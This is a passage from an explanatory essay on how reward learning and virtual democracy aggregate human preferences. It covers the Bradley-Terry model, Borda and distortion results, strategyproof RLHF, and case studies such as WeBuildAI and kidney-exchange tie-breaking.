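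The link between picks and scores is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r(y)$ is the score of answer $y$, the probability that a judge picks $y$ over $z$ is

$$P(y \succ z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(z))}} .$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being picked. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed picks most probable. With only two answers, if a share $p$ of the picks goes to $y$, its fitted lead is $\ln(p/(1-p))$.

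This model suits one person who sometimes makes mistakes, but pooling applies it to people who disagree. If 70% of the picks go to $y$, every judge may lean towards $y$ and pick it seven times in ten, or 70% of the judges may always pick $y$ and the rest never do. The fitted lead is 0.85 in both cases. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes the loss function, the formula that training minimises, as an implicit aggregation rule, and finds similar hidden rules in learned auctions and ranking models.

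### A mild majority against a minority with much at stake

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 of 100 users value an answer about the grants 1 point less than an answer about something else, and the other 20 value it 10 points more. On average, users value the grant answer more by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points.

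If everyone's picks follow the Bradley-Terry model, the high-income users reject the answer that mentions the grants 73% of the time, and the low-income users almost never do. About 58% of the pooled picks then go against that answer. Its fitted score is 0.34 lower than the other answer's, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. Raising the stakes for the 20 low-income users from 10 points to 100 would make almost no difference, because they already pick the grant answer nearly every time.

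Inconsistent picks do carry some information about how strongly people feel. If the 80 users lost only 0.1 points each, they would choose almost at random, and 58% of the picks would favour the grant answer. But if they always picked the answer they slightly preferred, 80% of the picks would go against the grant answer, however little they cared. According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, many developers discard even this information by replacing the judges' picks on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. The result is the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win.

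### The voting rule inside the fitted score

Without that step, the hidden rule is the Borda count, as it was for direct preference optimisation. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. The fitted scores then rank answers by the average probability that a judge prefers them to a randomly drawn alternative. The reason is that the best-fitting scores must reproduce each answer's overall win rate:

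$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(z))}}\right] .$$

The right-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so a higher win rate always means a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

The Borda count rewards answers that few people mind, so it can favour bland ones. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of user who want summaries of different lengths.

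| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Win rate against the other two | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

Medium summaries have the lowest average value but the highest win rate. Their lead is tiny, but training a chatbot hard for high scores can turn it into a large change in behaviour.

Small changes in the mix of answers that judges see can also change the winner. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, the winner changes when a third answer's share of the samples rises from 2% to 4%. To see how often this could happen with real disagreements, they estimated rewards from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing the mix of answers altered the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the winner for 136. More data would not help, because the calculation already assumed unlimited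 comparisons.

Chatbots make this problem worse because they generate many near-copies of the same answer. Adding ten paraphrases changes the set of answers that every other answer is compared against. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that gives less weight to answers that are close to many others, so a new paraphrase barely changes the scores. But someone still has to define when two answers are close, much as someone had to decide whether two roads to the far pantry were one action or two.

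### Overruling everybody

A reward model that can score each answer independently will never contradict a unanimous group. Real reward models must also score answers nobody has judged, so they learn general features instead. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. They proved that, for a broad class of loss functions including the Bradley-Terry one, the fitted model can rank one answer above another even when every judge prefers the second. It can also fail to produce a ranking that majorities support on every pair, even when some choice of weights would produce it.

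For example, suppose a charity gives families boxes of food. Of these families, 60% value each extra kilo of rice at 3 and each extra kilo of beans at −1, because beans take so long to cook. The other 40% value rice at −1 and beans at 3. Every family therefore gains 2 from an extra kilo of each. The charity mostly shows families pairs of boxes that differ by either ten kilos of rice or one kilo of beans, and every family picks the box it prefers.

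In the rice comparisons, 60% pick more rice, so ten kilos of rice get a fitted value of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$ = 0.405, or about 0.04 per kilo. In the bean comparisons, 60% pick fewer beans, so a kilo of beans gets −0.405. An extra kilo of each therefore has a fitted value of about −0.36. That value stays negative even if one in fifty comparisons offers exactly this change and every family picks it.

Ge and colleagues designed a rule that avoids both failures, and two later papers try to repair the standard approach. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that produces fewer violations than the Bradley-Terry fit. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) studies larger reward models and better-chosen comparisons. It proves that weighted sums respect unanimity in an idealised case, where the comparisons cover all directions evenly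 and the two options are always equally far apart. The food boxes fit this result because, if the rice comparisons also differed by one kilo, the values for rice and beans would cancel out and the unanimous picks would decide.

### How much can comparisons lose?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the loss in utility with a quantity called distortion. It is the worst-case ratio between the highest average utility that any policy could achieve and the average utility of the policy that the method learns. A distortion of 2 means that people could end up with half the average utility that was possible. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a number $\beta$ describes how reliably people pick what they prefer. At $\beta = 5$, someone picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99.3% of the time.

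Gölz and colleagues proved that when each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}} ,$$

which is about 2.5 at $\beta = 5$. The proof uses an intense minority. Suppose about 2.5% of people value answer A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and everything else at 0.01. A has an average value of about 0.025, and every other answer about 0.01. Yet with $\beta$ at 5, every comparison comes out even. The minority's near-certain picks balance the slight lean of everybody else, so no method can find A except by guessing.

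| Method | Worst-case distortion for large $\beta$ |
|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least about $\beta/2$ |
| Nash learning | About $\beta/2$ |
| RLHF, free to choose any answer | At least about $\beta$, at most of order $\beta^2$ |
| RLHF, kept close to the original model | At least exponential in $\beta$ |

Nash learning looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat, on average, in head-to-head comparisons. It does this without giving each answer a single score. For Dina, Emil and Farah, whose majority preferences formed a cycle, it would choose each of the three options a third of the time.

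RLHF does so badly in the last row because it has to fit one set of scores to conflicting choices. If most comparisons involve a popular answer that the original model almost never gives, the scores are accurate for that answer and poor for the others. The penalty for moving away from the original model then forces the chatbot to choose among the others, using scores that may rank them wrongly.

These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF does when judges compare answers in the same proportions as the original model gives them. The results also depend on comparing utilities between people, which welfare economists argue about. They assume that everyone's utilities have the same bounds and everyone's picks are equally reliable, so a careless judge is treated as having weak preferences.

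### Keeping people and groups apart

Shirali and colleagues proved that no number of anonymous comparisons is enough to determine which answer has the highest average reward. Recording which picks came from the same person adds a good deal of information. Suppose again that 70% of the picks go to $y$, and that each judge picks twice. If every judge is unsure and picks independently each time, 49% will pick $y$ both times, compared with 70% if the judges are firmly divided. The researchers use these paired picks to estimate how much people disagree, and correct the training accordingly.

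With more information, the program can fit a separate reward model for each type of person and average the results. This keeps the disagreement visible, so someone can choose a welfare function other than the average. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions on people's preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. A designer could then maximise Nash welfare or protect the worst-off, which isn't possible with only one anonymous comparison from each person.

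Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. They tested it on a dataset in which some judges had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. Judging answers by the low end of their range cut this to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 68% to 66%. Using the low end makes sense for dangerous requests, but it also penalizes answers that are merely controversial.

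Another option is to give different groups different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) introduces a method that learns from one comparison per user and matches the best possible distortion bound for every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. Giving groups different answers works well for choosing coffee and for many chatbot responses, but not for allocating kidneys or setting tax rates.

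### What a sample can say about a population

No company can ask everybody about everything. In *Representative Social Choice*, Qiu (2024) treats each judgement as a random draw of one person and one issue, and asks when a decision based on the sample will suit the population. For yes-or-no issues, the number of judgements needed grows roughly in proportion to the complexity of the set of policies being considered, because a very flexible policy can match the sample by accident without suiting the population. The number also grows with the inverse square of the tolerated error, so halving the error takes about four times as many judgements.

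With enough judgements, the policy that agrees most often with the people in the sample comes close to the highest average agreement, across people and issues, that any available policy could achieve for the population. If questions about dialysis make up 1% of the issues, a policy can be within one percentage point of that maximum and still get every one of them wrong. Average agreement also doesn't measure how much people care about an issue. For issues with three or more options, Qiu proves impossibility theorems like Arrow's for samples.

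The guarantee requires random draws from the right population. Hiring ten times as many paid online workers only gives a more precise estimate of what paid online workers think. (How large a sample a formal proof of alignment needs is a separate question.)

### Different answers on different days

Researchers usually ask each survey question once, assuming that people would give the same answer next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this assumption by asking people to choose which of two fictional patients should get a kidney. They ran one study with 30 people and another with 82. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and their details shuffled to make the repetition harder to notice. The researchers designed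 three of the six to be easy and three to divide opinion.

In the larger study, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the easy pairs, but only 86% to 88% on the divisive ones. Across both studies, 10% to 18% of answers to divisive pairs differed from the person's usual choice. One such pair was a choice between a patient who would gain 25 years of life and another who would gain 20 but had waited two years longer and could work more hours afterwards. Few of these changes look accidental, because the larger study asked people to confirm each choice and they went back in under 2% of cases. People changed their answers more often on pairs that they found difficult or took longer to decide.

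Boerstler and colleagues found that models fitted to different sessions made significantly different predictions, but they did not measure whether the group's overall verdict changed. Individual changes may partly cancel out in a large survey, so their findings are weaker evidence against pooled data than against a model of one person's morals built from a single session.

The result is also a problem for the Bradley-Terry model, which treats inconsistency as a sign of weak preference. If someone picks the same patient 86% of the time, the model fits a gap of 1.8 between the two patients, and at 99% the gap is 4.6. But a person who wavers between two dying patients may care intensely about both. The model gives that choice less weight than an easy one that hardly matters to them.

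### Judges who answer strategically

People may also give false answers on purpose. A theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s limits how far any voting rule can prevent this. Suppose a rule picks one winner for every possible set of rankings and is strategyproof, meaning nobody can ever gain by misreporting. Then either one fixed voter always gets their favourite, or the rule only ever chooses between two fixed options.

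Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied this to reward learning. They showed that, for one existing method, a single dishonest judge can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad by claiming to care enormously about a feature that matters to nobody. But strategyproof methods can also perform badly. With $k$ judges, any such method can achieve as little as $1/k$ of the best possible welfare, because it may have to follow one judge and ignore the others.

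Their compromise, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, accepts a small incentive to lie. ("MLE" stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the best-fitting weights for one judge.) It works in three steps:

- Estimate how much weight each judge puts on each feature, with a margin of error.
- For each feature, take the median of the judges' weights, allowing for every value within those margins.
- Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of the possible medians.

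Using the median discourages exaggeration. If three judges give a feature weights of 2, 3 and 4, and the last one claims 40 instead, the mean jumps from 3 to 15 but the median stays at 3. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the most that judge $i$ can gain by lying is of order $\kappa_i\sqrt{d/n}$. Here $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons each judge makes, and $\kappa_i$ is larger when those comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. Quadrupling the number of comparisons therefore halves the bound. The shortfall in welfare also shrinks as the number of judges grows, but only if each judge makes many more comparisons.

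This guarantee needs two strong assumptions. Each judge's reward must be a weighted sum of known features, and the system must be able to adjust each feature without changing the others. A chatbot might roughly be able to do that with tone and length. The charity can't, because its van has limited space and carrying more rice leaves less room for beans.

The median has a drawback even when everybody is honest, because it ignores sincere extreme answers as well as false ones. The median college applicant puts a weight of −1 on hearing about Pell Grants, so the method would leave the grants out, even though the average weight is +1.2. Designers who worry about lying will want the median, while those who worry about neglecting minorities will want something closer to the average. The choice should depend on who is answering. An anonymous worker who judges a few hundred chatbot answers has little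 to gain from lying, but a pantry manager whose deliveries depend on the reply has a lot to gain.

### Steering the result through the questions

The people who design the survey have more power over the result than any judge. Baum points out that they can choose loaded wording, leave out options, or weight the answers to amplify the views they like. They can also steer the result without doing anything that looks improper, because there are usually several defensible ways to ask and count. A designer can find the one that gives the result they prefer and defend it on principle. The charity's director, who wants short trips, could survey equal numbers of drivers and families and defend this as balanced.

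Baum suggests that such influence may be good if the group's existing collective process supports it, if it improves who is counted or how, or if an ethical theory that doesn't rely on counting opinions favours it. Teaching ethics and open political argument both change the values that a later survey will find, yet few people would want to stop either. The campaign for women's suffrage changed who was counted. The survey itself can't supply a standard for judging influence, just as it can't settle who votes.

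Some cases are still hard even with a standard. Before asking families about lentils, the charity might tell them how much protein lentils contain, which would probably make their answers better informed. It might also tell them that lentils are the cheapest item in the warehouse, which is just as true but would push some families to accept them out of gratitude. The charity could at least publish its exact wording and test different versions on separate random samples, so that everyone could see how much the wording affected the answers.

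## What happened when systems were built from real people's choices?

Virtual democracy uses models to predict people's votes, so they don't have to vote on every decision. If a charity asked its drivers and families to vote on where the van should take each load, most of them would soon stop answering. With virtual democracy, they first judge some example cases, and a program learns a separate model of each person from those judgements. For each new case, each model predicts how that person would rank the options, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings.

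### Letting models vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) developed an early system of this kind for self-driving cars in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They modeled the preferences of 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, using their answers to the website's questions about whom a car should save in an unavoidable crash. A car can't consult that many models in a split second, so the researchers compressed them beforehand into one model of society's preferences. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2020) write in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* that this compression may lose a good deal of accuracy. It also makes the voting rule almost irrelevant, because nearly all reasonable rules pick the same option from the compressed model.

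A food charity has few voters and doesn't need a split-second answer, so it can use every voter's model for each decision. The voting rule then matters, because the models make mistakes. In Kahng and colleagues' own food project, the models predicted about 90% of comparisons correctly. The researchers looked for rules that would usually rank options the same way on predicted preferences as on true ones. They proved that the Borda count does this when one option leads another by a moderate number of points per voter, and that the risk of a reversal shrinks exponentially as voters are added. They also proved that no such guarantee holds for rules, such as the Copeland rule, that follow the majority on every pair of options whenever those majorities form a consistent ranking.

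Prediction errors can reverse a majority vote. Suppose 60 of 100 voters rank the near pantry one place above the far one, and the other 40 rank the far pantry ten places above the near one. Models easily confuse options that a voter ranks side by side. If they get 30% of those close cases wrong and none of the others, only 42 of the predicted votes favour the near pantry, and it loses its majority. Under the Borda count, the far pantry wins either way, by 400 − 60 = 340 points on the true rankings and 400 + 18 − 42 = 376 on the predicted ones. But most of the real voters preferred the near pantry, so a rule's resistance to prediction errors, though good, doesn't settle whether voters would want that rule.

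### WeBuildAI

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-documented attempt at virtual democracy. The researchers spent a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers take surplus food from shops to organisations such as pantries and shelters. The non-profit's dispatchers chose a recipient for each donation by hand, sometimes more than 100 times a day. They tended to think of places they had used recently, so 20% of the organisations got 70% of the donations, though nobody had planned this.

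The program used 23 models, covering three employees, eight recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. All but one of the participants were white. None of the models represented the people who eat the food. Lee and colleagues had no contact details for them and thought these people knew too little about the deliveries to weigh the effects on everyone, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. In the charity example, the manager of Ben's pantry would have had a vote in his place.

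Each participant compared 40 to 50 random pairs of recipients that differed in travel time, local poverty and income, access to fresh food, size, and how recently and how often they had received donations. Most participants later also wrote their own scoring rule. Of the 15 who then chose between their rule and a model learned from their comparisons, 10 preferred the model and 5 preferred the rule.

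A person's written rule and their answers to pairwise comparisons could reflect different priorities. One employee's rule favoured poorer areas, but her comparisons favoured short trips, because the concrete pairs made her think about daily operations. She kept the model that favoured short trips. A shelter director kept his written rule because he believed that policy should come from principles, even though it predicted only 76% of his answers and the model built from his comparisons predicted 90%.

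Participants also chose how much each group should count, and *WeBuildAI* used the average of their answers. This gave employees 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Of every 100 votes, each of the three employees had about 15 and each recipient organisation had three. Even the donors mostly agreed that donors should count least. It is encouraging that people accepted unequal weights, but apart from the employees, everyone asked had answered an email from the organisation.

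The researchers then ran the program on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers'.

| | Dispatchers | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the lower half of organisations | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gini index (0 is equal, 100 is one organisation getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
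| Median poverty rate of the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median income of the area served | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Drawing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, a more equal distribution than the program achieved, so spreading the food around took no knowledge of anyone's preferences. The participants' models sent more food to poorer areas, which neither random draws nor the dispatchers did. The organisations that dispatchers had remembered most often would have received fewer donations, with one dropping from 59 to at most 20.

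The shorter trips are less certain. The simulation excluded recipients that were closed or couldn't take that kind of food, but dispatchers may also have sent food farther because a nearby pantry refused it, and the records didn't show those refusals. The program was designed to list twelve recommendations and leave the choice to a dispatcher, who might know, as one employee put it, that somebody "loves peaches and they make peach pies". Lee and colleagues had not yet deployed it when they published, but planned to do so next.

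Taking part changed what people thought of the organisation. All participants said including several groups made the process fairer. But one volunteer trusted the organisation less after seeing how little weight its employees gave to poverty and food access.

### Breaking ties between kidney patients

In a kidney exchange, patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors. A computer searches for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and often several sets tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used public opinion to choose among the tied sets.

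The researchers first asked 100 paid online workers which facts about a patient should matter. Age came up most often, though the instructions had mentioned it as an example, followed by health-related behaviour and general health. Another 289 workers then compared every pair of eight fictional patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and was otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The researchers fitted one Bradley-Terry score per patient type to all the answers, so this was pooled feedback, not virtual democracy. They used the scores only to break ties, because the workers had not said whether two favoured patients should come before three others.

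In simulations of five years of daily matching, the standard program and the adapted one each matched about 62% of patients. The standard program treated all eight patient types alike, while the adapted one matched young, healthy patients who rarely drank nearly twice as often as old, heavy drinkers with cancer.

Almost all of this difference was among pairs that are hard to match, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other patients did about equally well under both programs. A patient's age and drinking therefore affected their chances mainly if they were in one of these hard-to-match pairs.

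The size of the scores had little effect on the matches. Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order and got very similar matches, although the two sets of numbers can produce different matches. Here are four of the eight types.

| Patient | Fitted score | Evenly spaced score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drank, healthy | 1 | 1 |
| 30, rarely drank, cancer | 0.236 | 0.999 |
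| 70, rarely drank, healthy | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 70, drank heavily, cancer | 0.003 | 0.993 |

If the program must choose between helping the first and last patients and helping the middle two, the fitted scores favour the first and last by 1.003 to 0.306. The evenly spaced scores favour the middle two by 1.996 to 1.993. Such conflicts evidently had little effect in the simulated exchange. This weakens the objection that Bradley-Terry scores measure strength of feeling badly, at least when a program only breaks ties. It doesn't settle the larger moral question of whether to rank patients by age and drinking at all.

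Freedman and colleagues advise against using their scores in a real exchange and say that doctors, patients and donors should help set the scores used there. They assumed in their simulation that patients would not change their behavior in response to the rule. If heavy drinking lowered a patient's priority, patients would have a reason to hide it from their doctors.

### Putting the rule itself to a vote

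Another approach is to let a program invent a rule, then have people try it and vote on it. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues did this with an online investment game in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). Each player received some money and chose how much to keep and how much to put into a shared fund, which grew before a rule divided it among the players. The researchers used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a reward, to find a rule that most players would vote for. Players tried both the learned rule and one designed by people, and a majority voted for the learned rule. It partly offset the inequality in starting wealth and penalised players who contributed little.

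A 2025 follow-up, *Deep mechanism design*, explains why two simpler rules fall short. Suppose one player starts with 10 coins and three others with 2 each, and the fund grows by 60%. A libertarian rule returns each player's own contribution with its growth. If everyone contributes everything, the rich player ends with 16 coins and the others with 3.2 each, so the gap widens and the poorer majority objects. An egalitarian rule splits the fund equally, which would give everyone 6.4 coins if they all contributed everything. But the rich player does better by keeping the 10 coins and taking a quarter of the fund the others built, for a total of 12.4, which leaves the others with 2.4 each.

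When everyone starts with the same amount, the libertarian rule works well, because it gives every player a reason to contribute and people quickly learn to do so. Even then, the learned rule won more votes. It paid contributors more than their contributions had earned. *Deep mechanism design* suggests this may have helped players learn faster.

These votes are better evidence of what people want than answers about fictional patients, because the players had experienced the results. But they are weak evidence of fairness, because with three poor players and one rich one, a rule could win every vote by three to one however badly it treated the rich player, as long as that player kept contributing. A game also leaves out most of what happens when a government redistributes money, such as people moving abroad or organising against the rule.

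### Measuring a system by its impact

None of these three projects compared how well each person fared when the same people's preferences were combined in different ways. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison on four sets of existing choices. Nobody deployed the resulting systems.

Each case $z$ in their framework is a choice between two options, and $\alpha_z$ lists how the first differs from the second on each feature. Person $n$ has a list of weights $\theta_n$, one per feature. Multiplying matching entries and adding them up, written $\alpha_z \cdot \theta_n$, gives how much $n$ prefers the first option. The system has its own weights $\theta$ and picks the first option with probability $\sigma(\alpha_z \cdot \theta)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the Bradley-Terry formula.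 Person $n$'s welfare is the average gain over tossing a coin in every case:

$$U_n = \mathbb{E}_z\left[(\alpha_z \cdot \theta_n)\left(\sigma(\alpha_z \cdot \theta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right] = \theta_n \cdot \mathbb{E}_z\left[\alpha_z\left(\sigma(\alpha_z \cdot \theta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right] = \theta_n \cdot \psi .$$

The second step works because $\theta_n$ is the same in every case, so it can move outside the average. The remaining factor, $\psi$, is the impact vector, which is how much more of each feature the system delivers than coin tosses would. It is the same for everybody. Welfare is linear in $\psi$, so a system whose impact is halfway between those of two others gives each person the average of the welfare those two would give.

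Suppose the charity faces two equally common choices. In one, pantry A saves 20 minutes of driving, while pantry B serves an area whose poverty rate is 10 points higher. In the other, pantry C serves an area whose poverty rate is 30 points higher, while pantry D saves 10 minutes. Carla, the driver, values each minute saved at 4 and each point of poverty at 1. Ben values each minute at 0 and each point at 3.

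| Always choose | Minutes saved | Points of poverty | Carla's welfare | Ben's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| A and D | 7.5 | −10 | 20 | −30 |
| B and C | −7.5 | 10 | −20 | 30 |
| B and D | −2.5 | −5 | −15 | −15 |

The two middle columns are the impact vectors. On a graph, they are the corners of a parallelogram, and a system that sometimes chooses at random can reach any point inside it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the possible impacts always form a flat-sided solid of this kind, and that each point inside it corresponds to one set of system weights, ignoring differences in weights that don't affect any of the cases. A designer can therefore decide what consequences people should get and then find the system that produces them. The utilitarian choice, here A and C, is one of the corners.

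### Preventing lies and limiting harm

The framework yields a family of strategyproof rules, which count each person's report only as a vote for one side of each choice and never make an option less likely when it gains a vote. Exaggerating therefore has no effect, and a false vote can only help the side the person likes less. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule them out, because it assumes people may rank the possible outcomes in any order, whereas here each person's welfare is the sum of their welfare from separate choices.

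Random dictatorship is the simplest method in the family. For each choice, the system draws a person at random and does what that person would want. A single model that answers with the right probabilities can match the average results of a lottery among separate models, either exactly or as closely as the designer likes, so the system doesn't need to run the lottery.

A random dictatorship can leave both Carla and Ben worse off than they need to be. They disagree about both choices, so an even lottery between them amounts to tossing a coin, and each gets 0. Always choosing A and C would give each of them 15, because Carla cares most about the first choice and Ben about the second. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to the share of welfare a random dictatorship can lose in this way.

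When a system is trained on judges' pooled feedback and the training questions match those it will face, its impact is provably the same as if it answered each question by copying a randomly drawn judge. If judges always pick the option they prefer, the method is strategyproof, meaning that no judge can gain by misreporting their preferences. But if they choose less consistently when they care less, a judge can gain influence by pretending to care more.

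One can also use the framework to maximise total welfare while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Suppose Ana joins Carla and Ben. Her pantry is in a better-off area, so she loses 1 for each point of poverty. Choosing A and C gives her −5 and the three of them a total of 25. If nobody may do worse than under coin tosses, the average poverty rate has to stay level, because Ana needs it not to rise and Ben needs it not to fall. The highest total then comes from always choosing A and choosing C two thirds of the time. Carla gets about 16.7, and Ana and Ben get 0. Ben gets 15 less than he would if the system always chose A and C, while Ana is spared a loss of 5.

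### Results on four kinds of choice

The kidney data came from surveys in which people judged pairs of patients over many sessions, sometimes changing their answers from day to day. The food data came from 19 participants in WeBuildAI. The data on language-model answers came from the choices of 2,387 people in a survey across five countries, and the trolley problems came from the Moral Machine.

| | Average gap between majority and minority, in points | Welfare lost by random dictatorship | Answers predicted correctly |
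|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 66 | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Language-model answers | 60 | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food | 52 | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41 | 41.8% | 60.1% |

The losses are measured against the utilitarian optimum, and they grow as people agree less. For kidneys and food, people mostly wanted the same things but differed in how much they wanted each one. Those differences are still enough to split a vote when the nearer pantry is in the richer area.

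When the systems chose language-model answers, the utilitarian rule, pooled feedback and random dictatorship all left some people worse off than coin tosses would have. Welfare floors prevented this, but average welfare fell as the floor rose, and most of that loss came from protecting a small number of people. Random dictatorship spread welfare most evenly when people's choices were close to certain.

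The trolley figure is the least reliable. A model that predicts 60% of a person's answers is only a little better than guessing, and the researchers had to estimate 20 weights from about 69 answers per person, so some of the apparent disagreement is probably error. All four figures also rely on adding up utilities whose scale depends on how consistently each person chose, so they share the problem of counting someone who answers inconsistently as someone who hardly cares.

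The framework assumes that utilities are linear in the features, so each extra year of life is worth as much as the last. Designers can relax this assumption by adding features, such as the square of the years gained. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this and found that squared terms predicted kidney choices better for 56 of 77 people. The terms improved predictions for only 3 of 19 people on food and 1 of 200 on trolley problems, because there were too few answers to fit the extra weights. If the squared terms were right, a utilitarian system that ignored them would lose between 0.9% and 4% of welfare. So assuming linearity matters much less than the choice between the rules. A feature the designer left out could matter more, and this test can't detect it.

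### Effects over time

The studies differ in who lost and in how long anybody watched.

| | What ran | Period | Who lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WeBuildAI* | Past donations, allocated again | Five months of records | Organisations that dispatchers had favoured |
| Freedman and colleagues | Simulated exchange | Five simulated years | Hard-to-match patients of 70 with cancer or a history of heavy drinking |
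| Koster and colleagues | Votes by real players | An online game | Players who contributed little |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues | Calculations from past choices | None | People whose wishes differed from most others' |

None of these studies followed people long enough to see whether a system changed what those people wanted. The kidney simulation covers the longest period, and patients who are passed over stay in its pool, but the public's scores never change. In the impact framework, earlier decisions don't affect the mix of future choices, although a charity that lets a pantry close can't choose that pantry later.

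Food charities have since started using matching software. *Automating Food Drop* (2024) describes a platform, running since April 2024, that offers truckloads of rejected food to one food bank after another until one accepts. Its designers chose the matching algorithm based on theory and experiments.

At 412 Food Rescue, which now works in more than 25 cities, researchers have turned to studying which volunteers to notify about each trip. *Contextual Budget Bandit for Food Rescue Volunteer Engagement* (2025) reports that earlier algorithms could leave some areas with far worse service than others. It also models volunteers' behaviour as changing with the notifications they get. Each volunteer has a state that may shift whether or not the program contacts them, and the program can send only a limited number of notifications. This model is a Markov decision process built around real people,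 and it can represent a driver who stops responding after too many messages. Finding out whether drivers also come to care less about poverty after two years of short trips would require repeating the WeBuildAI comparisons with the same people.

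## Can such a system be shown to be aligned before it is used?

Researchers used past donations, simulated exchanges and online games to test the systems built from real people's choices. Such tests can reveal faults, but they give little information about untested circumstances. If a system makes a thousand trial decisions without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time, and only if later decisions resemble the trials. Standard tests may also measure the wrong things. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues argue in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* that the benchmarks developers use for AI agents don't match the legal and procedural demands on public institutions.

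Berdoz and Wattenhofer want a proof of alignment before the system makes any decisions, because a single bad one could do serious harm. Trial and error is also ruled out, since a government can't try ruinous tax rates to see what happens. A proof requires a measurable definition of alignment and knowledge, from a source other than the agent, of what each action would do to society. In slides for a 2024 talk, Berdoz and Wattenhofer reduce government to two tasks that match these requirements: predicting the effects of each course of action and selecting the one with the highest social welfare.

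### The Social MDP

The Social MDP is a Markov decision process in which each state $s$ describes every person's situation and the environment they live in. There may be infinitely many states. The actions are a finite set of decisions that people have delegated to the agent, and $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward is the expected welfare of the next state, where welfare is a power mean $W_q$ of everyone's utilities.

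With a discount factor $\gamma$, the value of a policy $\pi$ is its expected future discounted social welfare:

$$\mathcal{W}^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, W_q(u(s_{t+1}))\right] .$$

An aligned agent always takes the actions that maximize this value. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the value lies between 0 and 10.

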